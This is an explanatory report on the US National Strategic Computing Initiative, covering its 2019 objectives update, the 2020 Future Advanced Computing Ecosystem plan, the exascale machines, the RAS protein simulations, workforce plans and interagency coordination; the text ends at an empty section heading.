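# The 2019 Update to the US National Strategic Computing Initiative and the 2020 Future Advanced Computing Ecosystem Plan

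## The 2015 computing initiative and its revision in November 2019

The National Strategic Computing Initiative (NSCI) is the US government's effort to coordinate its agencies' work on supercomputing. President Obama created it in July 2015 by Executive Order 13702, and its first objective was a machine far faster than any then in existence. The National Science and Technology Council's seven-page *National strategic computing initiative update* (2019) (the 2019 Update) recast the initiative's five objectives as three. Officials revised the objectives because the fast machine was within reach and because computing hardware, software and uses had all changed since 2015. A year later, the Council's *Pioneering the Future Advanced Computing Ecosystem* (2020) (the 2020 plan) turned the three objectives into a strategic plan for the agencies.

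The executive branch coordinates science and technology policy across agencies mainly through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress established in 1976, advises the president and leads that coordination. An NSTC subcommittee with 23 member agencies guides the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which covers federal computing research.

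### Executive Order 13702 and the 2016 plan

High-performance computing (HPC) is the use of aggregated computing power to go far beyond what a desktop computer or workstation can do. This definition comes from *High-Performance Computing* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. In practice, an HPC system connects thousands of processors through a fast network so that each can work on part of the same problem. Agencies use these systems to manage the nuclear stockpile and model the climate, among other purposes.

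Engineers rate these machines by the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part) they complete each second. A petaflop machine completes a million billion, and an exascale machine completes at least a thousand times as many.

The executive order, dated 29 July 2015, gave roles to ten agencies. The Department of Defense, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) were to lead. Two research bodies, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took on basic work for future computers. Five more agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health, were to tell designers early on what their missions would need from new systems. An executive council under the joint chairmanship of OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget then wrote the National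 Strategic Computing Initiative Executive Council's *National Strategic Computing Initiative Strategic Plan* (2016) (the 2016 plan). It has five objectives, all taken from the order:

1. Speed up delivery of a "capable exascale" system. In the fuller wording of NITRD's *National Strategic Computing Initiative (NSCI)*, this meant about 100 times the performance of the 10-petaflop systems of the day, across a range of applications that government needs.
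2. Bring together the technology for modelling and simulation, which calculates how a physical system behaves, and the technology for data analytics, which looks for patterns in large datasets. Builders had usually optimised a system for one or the other.
3. Find, over 15 years, a way forward for HPC after current semiconductor technology reaches its limits.
4. Increase the capacity and capability of a lasting national HPC "ecosystem", meaning software, hardware, networks and workforce together.
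5. Build a lasting collaboration between government, industry and universities, so that all three share the benefits of the research.

The word "capable" in the first objective excluded machines that could reach an exaflop only on a specialised benchmark. The council judged in 2016 that somebody could build a custom machine of that kind by the end of the decade, but that it would not hold that speed on realistic calculations. It would also be expensive to power, very difficult to program and short of memory, and it might fail during long runs. According to industry roadmaps, exascale systems without these faults would reach the market in the mid to late 2020s. The council's goal was to have one by the mid-2020s.

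DOE led the exascale programme. The Department of Defense was to focus on data analytics, and NSF on scientific discovery, the wider ecosystem and the workforce. The 2016 plan assigned 40 of its 71 activities to these three lead agencies, 19 to the two research bodies and 12 to the other five agencies.

The president's budget for fiscal year 2017 included $285 million for DOE's part of the initiative and $33 million for NSF's, but the council stated in a footnote to its 2016 plan that mentioning a planned programme did not amount to requesting funds for it. Officials later told GAO that agencies had generally received no funding to carry out the plan and had worked through existing programmes that happened to fit its objectives. The plan is therefore best read as a common description of work that agencies were mostly already doing or intending to do. DOE's exascale programme was by far the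 largest part of that work.

The initiative always covered more than arithmetic speed. The first of five themes in the 2015 announcement, as AIwire (2015) reproduced it, was to build systems that could apply "exaflops of computing power to exabytes of data". The 2016 plan also covered data, software and workforce, but they came after exascale in the order of objectives, and far less was spent on them.

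### Two reasons to reopen the objectives

In June 2019 the government asked the public whether the objectives still made sense. NITRD's *Request for Information on Update to Strategic Computing Objectives* (2019), published in the Federal Register on 18 June, gives two reasons. The first is that there had been significant near-term and long-term advances in support of exascale computing since 2015. The second is that the technical landscape had changed. The notice's examples include the growing role of network-centric and edge computing, the need for software that works across systems and stays usable for years, new hardware for particular kinds of calculation, and worries about the long-term future of computer designs.

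Edge computing means processing data on or near the device that produces it, such as a sensor or a scientific instrument, instead of sending everything to a distant data centre. It matters to a national computing strategy because the supercomputer then does only part of the processing. A weather forecast might begin with data from thousands of sensors, pass through a cloud service and end in a large simulation, so speeding up the simulation alone may do little to improve the whole process.

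The worry about computer designs goes back to Moore's law. According to a DOE workshop report, Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors per square inch of chip had doubled every year, and he expected the trend to continue. A related rule, Dennard scaling, held that smaller transistors need proportionately less power, so manufacturers could run them faster without overheating the chip. For decades, these two trends made old code run faster on each new generation of chips without any changes to the code. As the trends fade, extra performance has to come from different kinds of hardware, and programmers have to rewrite software to use it.

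Officials disagreed about how soon the number of features on a chip would stop growing. NITRD's *Future Computing Community of Interest Meeting* (2019), written by the organisers of an August 2019 meeting on the subject, said this would probably happen within a few years. The summary published afterwards, NITRD's *Future Computing Community of Interest Meeting of August 5-6, 2019* (2019), predicted another decade of growth. Both dates fell within the strategy's 15-year planning period.

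One response to the slowdown is heterogeneous computing, which combines different kinds of processors or systems in one piece of work. A central processing unit (CPU) handles general tasks, a graphics processing unit (GPU) performs many similar calculations at once, and other chips may serve a single purpose. Jeffrey Vetter, who chaired a 2018 DOE workshop on the subject, told ORNL (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in Tennessee) that for nearly two decades scientists had relied on fairly simple machines with one type of processor, one type of main memory and one type of connection between them. Combining different chips increases speed, but a program tuned for one mixture may run badly on the next, which is why the 2019 documents mention software so often.

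### How the committee gathered its evidence

In June 2019, OSTP and the NITRD subcommittee set up the Fast Track Action Committee on Strategic Computing, a temporary body with about five months to do its work. NITRD's *SC19 Birds of a Feather* (2019), the notice for a session at that year's main supercomputing conference, names four of the committee's leaders: Manish Parashar of NSF, Jake Taylor of OSTP, Bill Vanderlinde of DOE and Barry Schneider of NIST. The committee was to consult the NITRD subcommittee and the NSTC's groups on artificial intelligence (AI), quantum information and bringing laboratory research to market.

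The June notice listed seven questions for the public, with responses limited to ten pages and due by 23 August. Respondents could say which parts of the 2016 plan still deserved federal research money, which did not, and what the plan had missed. Other questions covered partnerships, training and future uses. NITRD (2019) made the committee's own leanings clear in a separate request for comments, which described the task as guiding strategic computing "beyond exascale" and listed cybersecurity, data curation, software maintenance and the supply of skilled people among the problems to address.

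The Computing Community Consortium, which represents American computing researchers, was among those who replied. Its director published extracts in Drobnis (2019), *CCC Response to NITRD RFI “Information on Update to Strategic Computing Objectives”*. The consortium argued that information technology can no longer rely on hardware improving unnoticed in the background, which leaves three options. Researchers can look for benefits that need no new hardware, design algorithms and hardware together (for example, with specialised chips or less precise arithmetic), or wait for technologies that replace CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), the standard way of making chips. The consortium advised pursuing all three. It also called the demand of AI and deep neural networks for processing, memory and bandwidth unsustainable, and wanted more work on the problem.

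Lockwood, an HPC specialist writing on his own time, was more critical. *Exascale's long shadow and the HPC being left behind* (Lockwood, 2020) contains the comments he submitted in August 2019, which begin with the objection that the five objectives of 2016 were in many ways incompatible with one another. He argued that DOE's purchases had shown that an exascale machine must rely on GPUs, which suit problems that scientists can reduce to dense linear algebra, roughly the multiplication of large, full tables of numbers. In his view, many important problems could not be reduced this way even by rewriting the code, so a strategy that equates leadership with exascale unintentionally excludes whole fields of science. He named nuclear stockpile stewardship and climate science as fields at risk, and asked for investment in more balanced machines, such as Japan's all-CPU Fugaku.

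Fugaku, a Japanese machine that used only CPUs, ranked first in the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers in 2021, so an all-CPU design could still lead the field. But DOE ordered El Capitan, a GPU-based system and one of its three exascale machines, for research on the nuclear stockpile. Lockwood's claim that GPUs ruled out such research was too strong, though adapting complicated programs to them did take effort.

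Lockwood and the consortium also differed over what should follow CMOS. He thought that federal agencies, their reviewers and the academics they fund knew too little about manufacturing to pick materials that industry could sell, and he wanted such research to go through partnerships between computing centres and chip companies. The consortium also encouraged industry to take part, but was more willing to back long-range research. Lockwood was more doubtful than the consortium about AI. He warned against letting deep learning dominate the agenda merely because it runs well on GPUs, and thought it very unlikely to become more important than simulation in scientific computing. Part of his case was that AI in production still ran mostly on single servers outside the largest internet companies, which is no longer true.

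His point about staff has held up better. HPC centres compete for engineers with technology companies that pay far more, so a shortage may mean that training has succeeded but the graduates have gone elsewhere. More courses would not fix that. He suggested intensive workshops where agency staff could meet potential recruits, and grants for mid-career retraining.

Between the call for comments and its deadline, the committee brought people from industry, universities and government to NITRD's offices in Washington on 5 and 6 August. The programme on the NITRD meeting page leaned towards hardware. Steve Scott of the supercomputer maker Cray spoke on what to do "beyond exascale" as CMOS nears its end, and Mike Mayberry of Intel spoke on computing in the 2030s. Thomas Sterling of Indiana University argued for designs that abandon the usual separation of processor and memory. The organisers had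 described data analytics, including AI and machine learning, as disruptive to high-end computing because it involves moving and storing so much data.

### What the 2019 Update contains

The committee's report carries the date 14 November 2019. In the official summary, NITRD's *National Strategic Computing Initiative Update* (2019), the committee lists three "refocused" objectives:

- Open up new forms of computation, digital and non-digital, to meet this century's challenges in science and technology.
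- Extend and improve the country's computing infrastructure and the wider ecosystem around it.
- Build new partnerships in computing, and enlarge existing ones, to keep the United States in the lead.

Non-digital computation includes quantum computers, which compute with the states of atoms or other quantum systems instead of ones and zeros. The infrastructure in the second objective ranges "from extreme-scale to edge-centered systems and beyond" and includes the networks, software, data and expertise that make these systems useful.

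Little of this was new in substance. The first objective continues the 2016 plan's search for a successor to current semiconductors, the second its work on the HPC ecosystem, and the third its collaboration with industry and universities. Two of the old objectives, exascale and the joining of simulation with data analytics, have no direct counterpart, though the update still covers very large machines and data as parts of the wider ecosystem. Nextgov's *White House Updates National Strategic Computing Initiative* (2019) described the revision as a much sharper emphasis on hardware, software, infrastructure and practical applications. That is a fair description of what remained without the exascale objective, but a less fair contrast with the 2016 plan, which already devoted pages to each of those subjects.

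ExecutiveGov's *White House Releases National Strategic Computing Initiative Update* lists two technical recommendations under the first objective. The government should adopt diverse hardware and software approaches, and it should advance the development and deployment of software tools, systems and frameworks. GAO also highlights the first recommendation and says its purpose is effective use of the country's computing ecosystem. A policy of diversity avoids relying on a single successor to the conventional chip. It also partly addresses Lockwood's complaint about a strategy built around GPUs, though he never heard back from the committee and assumed that nobody had listened. The committee went against him on his other complaint, about research into what comes after CMOS. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes the call for "a strong focus on post-Moore's Law hardware".

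For the second objective, FedManager's *White House Issues Update to National Strategic Computing Initiative* reports challenges in data, cybersecurity, workforce and cyberinfrastructure (the shared computers, networks and storage that researchers rely on). The committee saw room for improvement especially in cybersecurity and cyberinfrastructure. The third objective, partnerships, was a theme throughout the exercise because the officials behind the August meeting had concluded that better performance would now depend as much on new forms of cooperation as on new devices. The committee also proposed bodies to coordinate the agencies, including a new NSTC subcommittee.

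The 2019 Update included data and workforce in its second objective rather than making them separate objectives. None of the three objectives names AI, and neither does the official summary, in which the committee attributes the pace of change to "potentially disruptive technologies" and data-intensive applications. The committee can hardly have been unaware of AI, given whom it was to consult and what the consortium had told it. A year later, the National Science and Technology Council explained the same changes in much the same language in the introduction to the 2020 plan, but added AI and machine learning by name.

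In November 2019 the United States owned the two fastest supercomputers in the world, Summit and Sierra, and five of the top ten, but no one had announced a working exascale machine. FedManager was therefore wrong to report that the government had already accomplished the goals of 2016. The committee was planning for what would come after the first exascale machine, which was still more than two years away.

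### The exascale machines

According to GAO, DOE obligated about $2.2 billion for exascale computing in fiscal years 2016 to 2020. NSF cited $461 million and the Department of Defense about $169 million for the same purpose and period. Besides the computers, DOE's money supported 30 projects to write applications, in fields from chemistry to national security, and about 70 software products such as mathematical libraries. It also funded contracts with six companies to develop components. The three machines and their sites accounted for about $897 million of enacted funding from 2017 to 2020: $480 million for Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory, $338 million for Frontier at Oak Ridge and $79 million for El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, which was at an earlier stage.

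Lockwood thought DOE was paying too much to get the first American exascale systems sooner. It had moved their delivery from the mid-2020s to the early 2020s. He estimated that they would cost two to ten times as much as the machines they replaced and might draw 50 percent more power than the original target of 20 megawatts. He saw no matching increase in research to open the machines to scientists outside DOE's own exascale project.

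DOE's exascale computers arrived later than planned and in a different order. Early in 2019, DOE presented Aurora as the first American exascale computer. By September 2021, it expected Frontier later that year, Aurora in 2022 and El Capitan in 2023. Frontier passed an exaflop in the Top500 ranking of May 2022. Aurora did so in May 2024 and El Capitan in November 2024, still in time for the 2016 plan's mid-2020s goal.

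## What the November 2020 strategic plan asks for

The NSTC's Subcommittee on Future Advanced Computing Ecosystem (the FACE subcommittee), which the 2019 Update had proposed, wrote the 2020 plan. NITRD (2020) dates the plan to 18 November. The subcommittee drew on the 2019 Update and on an August 2020 workshop that OSTP held with government, universities, companies and nonprofits.

The plan, published by the National Science and Technology Council, has four objectives and 21 sub-objectives. Under each objective, the subcommittee listed steps for carrying it out and, in a separate box, named agencies and gave examples of work they were already doing. Only the steps are instructions, and they have no responsible agency, date or budget. Many begin with a vague verb such as "support" or "encourage".

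### What the computers would have to do

The subcommittee began with three kinds of application it expected to drive demand. The first, extreme-scale simulation, models a system at several scales and with several kinds of physics at once. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, for instance, combines models of different parts of the Earth system to improve its predictions. Scientists increasingly analyse the results while the simulation is still running.

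Data-intensive work starts from measurements. The subcommittee's examples include an NIH search for the coronavirus sequence in 32 petabytes (32 million gigabytes) of data that researchers around the world had collected over more than ten years. Such data is often stored in many places and formats, and some of it is confidential.

In real-time work, a result is useful only if it arrives soon enough to act on. After a disaster, responders may need an answer within minutes or seconds, using unreliable sensors and networks. Engineers can also combine live data with a simulation to steer an experiment, such as a wind-tunnel test, while it is running. Most supercomputers take jobs from a queue, which suits long simulations but not emergencies, so more speed alone would not meet this demand.

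### An example: simulating RAS proteins

The plan opens with a joint DOE and NIH project on RAS, a family of proteins that pass on growth signals inside cells. More than 30 percent of cancers involve mutations in RAS genes. *AI Meets Exascale Computing* (Bhattacharya, Brettin and colleagues, 2019), written by members of the project, describes the work. At that time, no drugs inhibited RAS, and biologists did not know in detail how RAS activates RAF, the next protein in the chain. The signalling takes place on the cell membrane, which is hard to reproduce in the laboratory, so the team simulated it.

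The difficulty is that the relevant events differ enormously in size and duration. The membrane's fats, or lipids, rearrange over micrometres and milliseconds, while RAS binds over nanometres and microseconds. *Machine Learning-driven Multiscale MD Workflows* (Pottier, Georgouli and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simulation of 1.5 million individual atoms covers about 14 nanoseconds a day on a GPU of the type in the Sierra supercomputer. At that rate, one millisecond would take almost 200 years. A coarse-grained simulation, which treats small groups of atoms as single beads, covers about a microsecond a day and would still take nearly three years to cover a millisecond.

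The team therefore combined a rough simulation of a large membrane with detailed simulations of small patches of it:

1. The large simulation tracks how the lipids and RAS proteins move across the membrane.
2. A machine-learning program, trained on earlier simulations, scores each small patch by how much it differs from the others.
3. The software rebuilds the most unusual patches as coarse-grained simulations and runs them.
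4. The results go back into the large simulation, which improves while it is running.

The team used all of Sierra, at Lawrence Livermore, to simulate a membrane one micrometre square with 300 RAS proteins. The run produced more than 100,000 detailed simulations, which averaged roughly two microseconds each and together covered over 200 milliseconds of protein behaviour. According to Bhattacharya and colleagues, this total was almost a hundred times the previous state of the art.

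The project is good evidence that some problems need simulation, machine learning and large datasets at the same time. Laboratory measurements and earlier simulations supply the data, and machine learning directs computing time away from near-duplicate simulations. Because that choice depends on a simulation that is still running, the programs have to work together. The project is weaker evidence for the real-time part of the plan, since nobody needs the answer within seconds. It has also produced knowledge about how RAS works, but not yet a treatment. For example, *Membrane lipids drive formation of KRAS4b-RAF1 RBDCRD nanoclusters on the membrane* reports that, in both experiments and simulations, binding to part of RAF makes RAS move more slowly and form larger clusters.

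The same project appears in the 2016 plan, where the National Strategic Computing Initiative Executive Council used it to illustrate what an exascale machine would be for. In 2020, the FACE subcommittee used it to argue for combining data, computing power, AI and expertise.

### Objective 1: shared computing and secure supply chains

The first objective is to treat the whole ecosystem as a strategic national asset. The new applications need several kinds of computing at once, but different agencies, universities and companies own the equipment. The subcommittee therefore proposed federating it, which means linking separately owned systems so that researchers can use them together. The other sub-objectives are to serve new kinds of application, secure the supply chains for components, speed up access to new types of computer while keeping existing ones running, and cooperate across sectors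 and with friendly countries.

The subcommittee proposed federating the systems through consortia and shared user agreements. It also wanted standard software that runs on many platforms, and a common protocol for secure multiparty computing, in which organisations calculate a joint result without revealing their data to one another.

The plan has no rule for deciding which agency gets priority when two need the same machine in the same week. A user agreement can only establish who may use it. The subcommittee's model for emergencies was the COVID-19 HPC Consortium, which went from idea to operation within days in March 2020. That precedent is encouraging, but the owners of the machines already agreed on what mattered most in the pandemic, whereas in ordinary times they have different missions.

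On supply chains, the steps include checking chip designs, looking for defects and anomalies during production, rebuilding domestic supplies of materials, equipment and expertise, and investing in domestic chip factories, or foundries. Wright (2020) highlighted supply-chain security in *NSTC Subcommittee Report*, the Computing Community Consortium's notice of the plan. This is also where the plan has the least detail relative to its ambition. The subcommittee covered domestic supply and foundries in one line, although a single advanced foundry costs billions of dollars.

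### Objective 2: software that lasts and data that others can use

Agencies depend on large software programs that took many years to write and are increasingly expensive to maintain. Adapting them to new hardware is slow and risky, but the subcommittee considered the investment crucial. The sub-objectives cover a lasting supply of scientific software, new software for new kinds of computers, shared data, trustworthy services and new forms of public-private partnership.

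The RAS project shows how heavy the burden can be, since its coordinating software relies on hundreds of packages and on experts in machine learning, molecular simulation and HPC. Pottier and colleagues believe these demands have greatly slowed the method's spread. In 2025 they released a smaller version that can run on a laptop, but scientists still had to set up the first few hundred simulations and train the machine-learning model by hand, and to stop the work whenever the model needed retraining.

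The plan's steps for software include teams that design hardware and programs together, support for open-source libraries, and wider use of formally verified microkernels. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, and formal verification means proving mathematically that it behaves as specified. Another step is to deploy software and applications that are ready for exascale computers and to plan for what comes after those machines.

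The subcommittee wanted agencies to make all open data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, known as the FAIR principles. A dataset needs an entry in a searchable catalogue, a standard way to retrieve it, a format that other systems can read, and enough documentation for a stranger to use it properly. Its proposed steps include trusted repositories, catalogues and management of data throughout its life. Because medical records and other sensitive data need protection, the subcommittee also asked for security procedures and methods for sharing data safely.

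### Objective 3: research on new computers, data and distributed systems

The plan's most urgent language is in its research objective, which refers to "existential threats" to the computing ecosystem. The subcommittee named three trends: the slowdown in chip improvement, the rapid growth of data and AI, and the move from single large machines to networks that extend from sensors to the cloud.

The slowdown has two parts, the fading of Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling. Under Dennard scaling, when every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor of *k*, its voltage and current each fall by *k*. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by *k*². The transistor's area also falls by *k*², so power per unit of area stays the same. Shalf (2020), in *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law*, dated the end of Dennard scaling to 2004 and expected Moore's law to flatten by 2025.

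The subcommittee described a shift away from von Neumann computers, the standard design since the 1940s. In these machines, instructions and data share one connection to the processor, so the machine cannot fetch an instruction and move data at the same time, a limit known as the von Neumann bottleneck. One way around it is to calculate inside the memory. IBM Research's *New algorithms open possibilities for training AI models on analog chips* describes chips that do this, but notes that many methods for training AI models need more precision than analog devices can realistically provide. Other candidates in the plan include quantum computers and neuromorphic computers, which imitate networks of nerve cells.

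Shalf, a computer scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives good reasons to doubt that such machines will take over. He argues that quantum and brain-inspired computers extend computing to problems that digital machines handle badly, but cannot replace them for the rest. A new transistor takes about ten years to get from the laboratory to commercial production, and in 2020 no laboratory had demonstrated an obvious successor to CMOS. He concluded that the only hardware options for the next decade were specialised chips and better ways of packaging them together. The 2016 plan was closer to this view, since new kinds of computer were expected to "augment" digital ones.

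Specialised chips can be very effective. Shalf cites Anton, a molecular simulation machine that ran nearly 180 times faster than general HPC systems of its day. But developing such a system costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and scientists' needs may change before it is ready. Companies with huge markets, such as those in AI, can bear this risk more easily than scientific users can. This is a strong argument for the kind of public support the subcommittee proposed.

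Much of that support would go through testbeds, trial systems where researchers can run real programs on hardware not yet ready for everyday use. The subcommittee wanted agencies to build them at realistic scale, open them to universities and industry, and make clear which technologies were mature and which were still experimental. It also wanted researchers to have ways to get prototype chips made. Agencies were to keep a national list of priorities for choosing between technologies and update it periodically, while still reserving money for speculative research.

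The remaining research steps deal with data and distributed systems. They include tools that help people without data-science training build models from data, better protection of private information, and software that lets one program use computers and storage in many places.

### Objective 4: training, careers and job classifications

The workforce objective is meant to address a shortage of people who can build, run and explain these systems. Students specialise more as they advance through formal education, but the subcommittee thought that computing staff needed breadth as well as depth, for example in data science, AI and privacy. Staff also have to work with older systems that institutions cannot easily replace. The sub-objectives are a more diverse workforce, training and retraining, better incentives and careers, cooperation between sectors, and learning on the job.

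Some steps are familiar, such as school programmes, internships and more work with community colleges and minority-serving institutions. The more distinctive ones concern careers, for which the subcommittee wanted professional criteria, government and institutional job classifications, and widely recognised certificates. A classification can matter a great deal to people who maintain scientific software and don't fit the usual categories of researcher or technician, because it gives employers a post to advertise and a path for promotion.

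This partly addresses Lockwood's concern about losing trained staff to industry. The plan also covers mid-career entrants, but it makes no proposal on salaries. Another step is to measure which training programmes succeed, which would at least show whether people stay.

### Where AI appears

The plan gives AI one of its 21 sub-objectives but not an objective of its own. That sub-objective, under research, is to improve AI, including in real time and at large scale, "with attributes of fairness and explainability". Elsewhere, the plan mainly discusses what AI requires of the system. Simulations and data analysis increasingly include AI, the shared resources have to support it, and the workforce has to learn it. An appendix summarises the American Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which President Trump created by executive order in February 2019. The subcommittee probably did not write another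 AI strategy because this one already existed.

The subcommittee named two limitations of machine learning. The first is an inability to handle inputs outside the training set. A model trained on past weather, for example, may fail in unprecedented conditions. "Inability" was too strong even in 2020, since models often handle new inputs that resemble their training data, but the risk was real. The second is that an adversary can manipulate a system, perhaps by slightly altering its input to produce a wrong answer. The subcommittee wanted a rigorous understanding of uncertainty, vulnerability and robustness before AI became part of important applications.

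The RAS project shows one way to limit the damage. Machine learning selects which patches to examine, but a physical simulation calculates what happens in them. A bad selection may waste computing time or miss something interesting, but it does not by itself make the detailed simulation wrong. The first step under the AI sub-objective is to support more work of this general kind, combining physics-based simulation with deep learning. Other steps are to give projects a mixture of HPC, cloud and GPU resources, and to attract AI researchers to computing centres by offering them large datasets.

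The last step is to maintain approaches beyond deep learning, including symbolic learning, which uses explicit rules or logical statements. The subcommittee did not explain why, but Shalf's comparison suggests a reason. He considers machine learning good at finding patterns but less reliable where users need precise, reproducible or explainable answers. Explicit rules are easier to inspect than the millions of numerical weights in a neural network.

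The plan names fairness and explainability as aims but has no programme for achieving them. None of the four steps would directly make AI fairer or easier to explain. Another group of research steps has "fairness" in its heading, but its items concern data integrity, security, partnerships and social aspects of computing in general. The closest match, listed in the box of existing work, is research by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and NIST on computer designs to help researchers evaluate explainability and identify bias.

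Two less prominent requests look better in hindsight, because large models trained on GPUs went on to drive much of the progress in AI. Under software and data, the subcommittee asked for support for training models with large numbers of parameters on very large datasets. Under testbeds, it asked for GPUs and storage at university and government centres to meet the "burgeoning demand" from AI research.

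### The objectives of 2016 and 2020 compared

GAO judged that the 2020 plan's four objectives broadly mirrored the five in the 2015 executive order. The subjects are similar, but their ranking changed considerably.

| 2016 objective | Place in the 2020 plan | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable exascale computing | Mainly a step under objective 2, software and data | Lost its separate objective |
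| 2. Joining simulation and data analytics | Spread across objectives 1, 2 and 3 | Lost its separate objective |
| 3. Computing beyond Moore's law | Objective 3, research | Kept, with data, AI and distributed systems added |
| 4. A lasting national HPC ecosystem | Objective 1, shared resources; objective 2, software and data; objective 4, workforce | Split into parts; software and data, and workforce, gained their own objectives |
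| 5. Public-private collaboration | Sub-objectives or steps under all four objectives | Lost its separate objective |

Much of what looks new in the 2020 plan was already in the 2016 plan, which covered reusable software, training, career paths for computational scientists and security under its ecosystem objective, as well as quantum and neuromorphic computing elsewhere. The 2020 plan gives software, data and workforce more prominence, more space and their own lists of steps, but agencies had been working on them for years.

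The 2020 plan's additions are more specific. The 2016 plan had no objective for securing supply chains, investing in foundries, or federating HPC with cloud and edge systems. It mentioned machine learning in particular agencies' research and deep learning in the cancer project, but set no general aim for AI or its fairness. The 2020 plan's job classifications and FAIR principles are also more specific than the 2016 plan's promises about careers and data.

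## Who coordinates the agencies, and what auditors found missing

The FACE subcommittee wrote the 2020 plan and was also to lead its execution. It replaced a 2015 arrangement that had begun to lapse after about 18 months.

### The Executive Council and the joint program office

Executive Order 13702 assigned coordination to an Executive Council co-chaired by the directors of OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB prepares the president's budget, so the council brought together the officials who set science policy and those who decide how much money to request. All ten agencies and the National Security Agency had seats.

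The order, which the National Strategic Computing Initiative Executive Council reprinted in its 2016 plan, gave the council 90 days to write an implementation plan. Every year for the next five years, the council had to document progress and update the plan as needed, and its co-chairs had to report to the president. OSTP officials told GAO that the council issued the implementation plan in October 2015, for official use only, and that the public 2016 plan was an update of it.

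The council could not force an agency to do anything. If members failed to agree, the co-chairs were to document the issues and possible solutions. The order left each agency's legal authority and OMB's budget role unchanged, and everything in it depended on Congress appropriating the money.

For routine work, the council created a joint program office, where agencies presented their progress at monthly meetings. NASA told GAO that it had presented two or three times, while the Department of Homeland Security said it was not involved. According to DOE and NSF officials, the office stopped meeting regularly after January 2017. GAO gives no reason, but President Trump took office that month, which probably contributed. The last meeting took place in June 2019. OSTP officials said they cancelled the rest because the Fast Track Action Committee had started work on the 2019 Update.

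OSTP officials knew of no progress reports by the council. Since OSTP's director co-chaired the council, it very likely never wrote any. The closest substitute was an appendix to NITRD's budget supplement for fiscal year 2018, which summarised what agencies had accomplished in fiscal year 2016. It described, for example, 14 efforts by six agencies on future computing technologies. Later supplements included nothing similar.

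Agencies did track their own programmes. NSF recorded the awards it made in support of the 2016 plan, but had no formal report on their combined results. Some outside experts GAO interviewed said that, without progress reports, they had limited knowledge of what agencies had achieved and what remained to be done. A university or chip company that wanted its research to complement the government's therefore had little information to guide it.

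### What the government adopted from the 2019 Update

The 2019 Update recommended an executive council and a new NSTC subcommittee, with yearly progress reports among their duties. The government replaced the old committee with the new subcommittee but did not fix the failure to report regularly. The 2020 plan's chapter on execution and coordination mentions no executive council or yearly reports, and the first progress report appeared only in 2024.

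The new body was also less senior. The heads of two White House offices had led the Executive Council, whereas the FACE subcommittee's co-chairs were mostly deputy directors, assistant directors and managers of agency computing. Officials at this level know the programmes well and may be more likely to attend meetings, but they are less able to settle a dispute between two departments or get money into a budget.

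### The FACE subcommittee

The FACE subcommittee came under the NSTC's Committee on Technology. According to the NSTC, it had nine co-chairs in November 2020: three each from NSF and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), two from DOE and one from OSTP. The OSTP co-chair was Manish Parashar, who had helped lead the Fast Track Action Committee while at NSF. The Department of Defense had no co-chair, although it was one of the three lead agencies.

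Another 16 members represented the remaining agencies, along with OMB, the National Security Agency, the US Geological Survey and NITRD's coordination office. OMB, which had co-chaired the Executive Council, was now an ordinary member. It told GAO that it had left policy to OSTP even as co-chair.

The subcommittee was responsible for helping agencies work together, avoiding conflict with related initiatives and keeping up with computing in other countries. It also had to host both unclassified and classified discussions. Nuclear weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies are important users of advanced computing, and they cannot discuss all their needs in public. Outsiders can therefore judge only part of the work. GAO limited its audit to unclassified activities.

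Another group, NITRD's High End Computing Interagency Working Group, did much of the later drafting. It coordinates federal efforts to research and provide the most capable computers. Eight of the ten agencies took part in the group, all except the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. An archived White House page places NITRD under the NSTC's committee on the science and technology enterprise, so the subcommittee in charge of the plan and the working group that wrote about its execution answered to different committees.

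In July 2021 the working group was writing a roadmap for the 2020 plan. Its members and NITRD staff also produced the National Science and Technology Council's *FY 2021–2023 Progress Report on Pioneering the Future Advanced Computing Ecosystem* (2024). Both bodies appear on the title page, but none of the FACE subcommittee's seven co-chairs at the time was on the 11-person writing team. The team did include Barry Schneider and Bill Vanderlinde, two leaders of the 2019 committee, and three people who had been members of the FACE subcommittee in 2020. Continuity seems to have come more from a fairly small group of officials who kept working on the subject than from the formal structure.

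### Powers and money

Under the charter of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), its committees help agencies plan together, advise on priorities and direct the subcommittees below them. Recommendations on major research issues go to the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for approval. The charter gives no committee the power to spend money or give orders to an agency.

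The FACE subcommittee describes its role just as modestly, saying that it "coordinates", "facilitates" and "provides a venue". Neither the 2020 plan nor the audit indicates that it had a budget. If an agency declined to share a machine or pay for a testbed, the subcommittee could only try to persuade it or appeal to more senior officials.

Quantum research had firmer legal support. According to an appendix to the 2020 plan, the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 defined the responsibilities of an NSTC subcommittee, a coordination office within OSTP and an advisory committee. It also authorised $1.2 billion over five years, though Congress still had to appropriate the money. The FACE subcommittee was created on the recommendation of a temporary committee, and the plan cites no law that required it.

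That made it easier to abolish. The charter sets an end date of 31 December 2021 for every subcommittee it lists, so even established ones needed renewal. The FACE subcommittee is missing from that list and from the archived White House page, perhaps because officials compiled both before it existed. The subcommittee was still active in June 2024.

### Which agency does what

The 2020 plan kept the three groups of agencies from the executive order:

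- The lead agencies, still the Department of Defense, DOE and NSF, develop the new systems and train the workforce.
- The foundational research agencies, NIST and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), gained a third member in DARPA. They work with industry to turn their research into commercial products.
- The deployment agencies, which tell designers what their missions need, are the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, NASA, NIH and NOAA.

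DARPA is part of the Department of Defense, which already had a role, so the change recognised a major funder of computing research but did not add a new department.

The 2020 plan no longer gives agencies individual assignments and describes only what each group of agencies does. In 2016, IARPA was to look for alternatives to standard semiconductors, NIST was to work on measurement, and each lead agency had its own area.

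### The COVID-19 HPC Consortium

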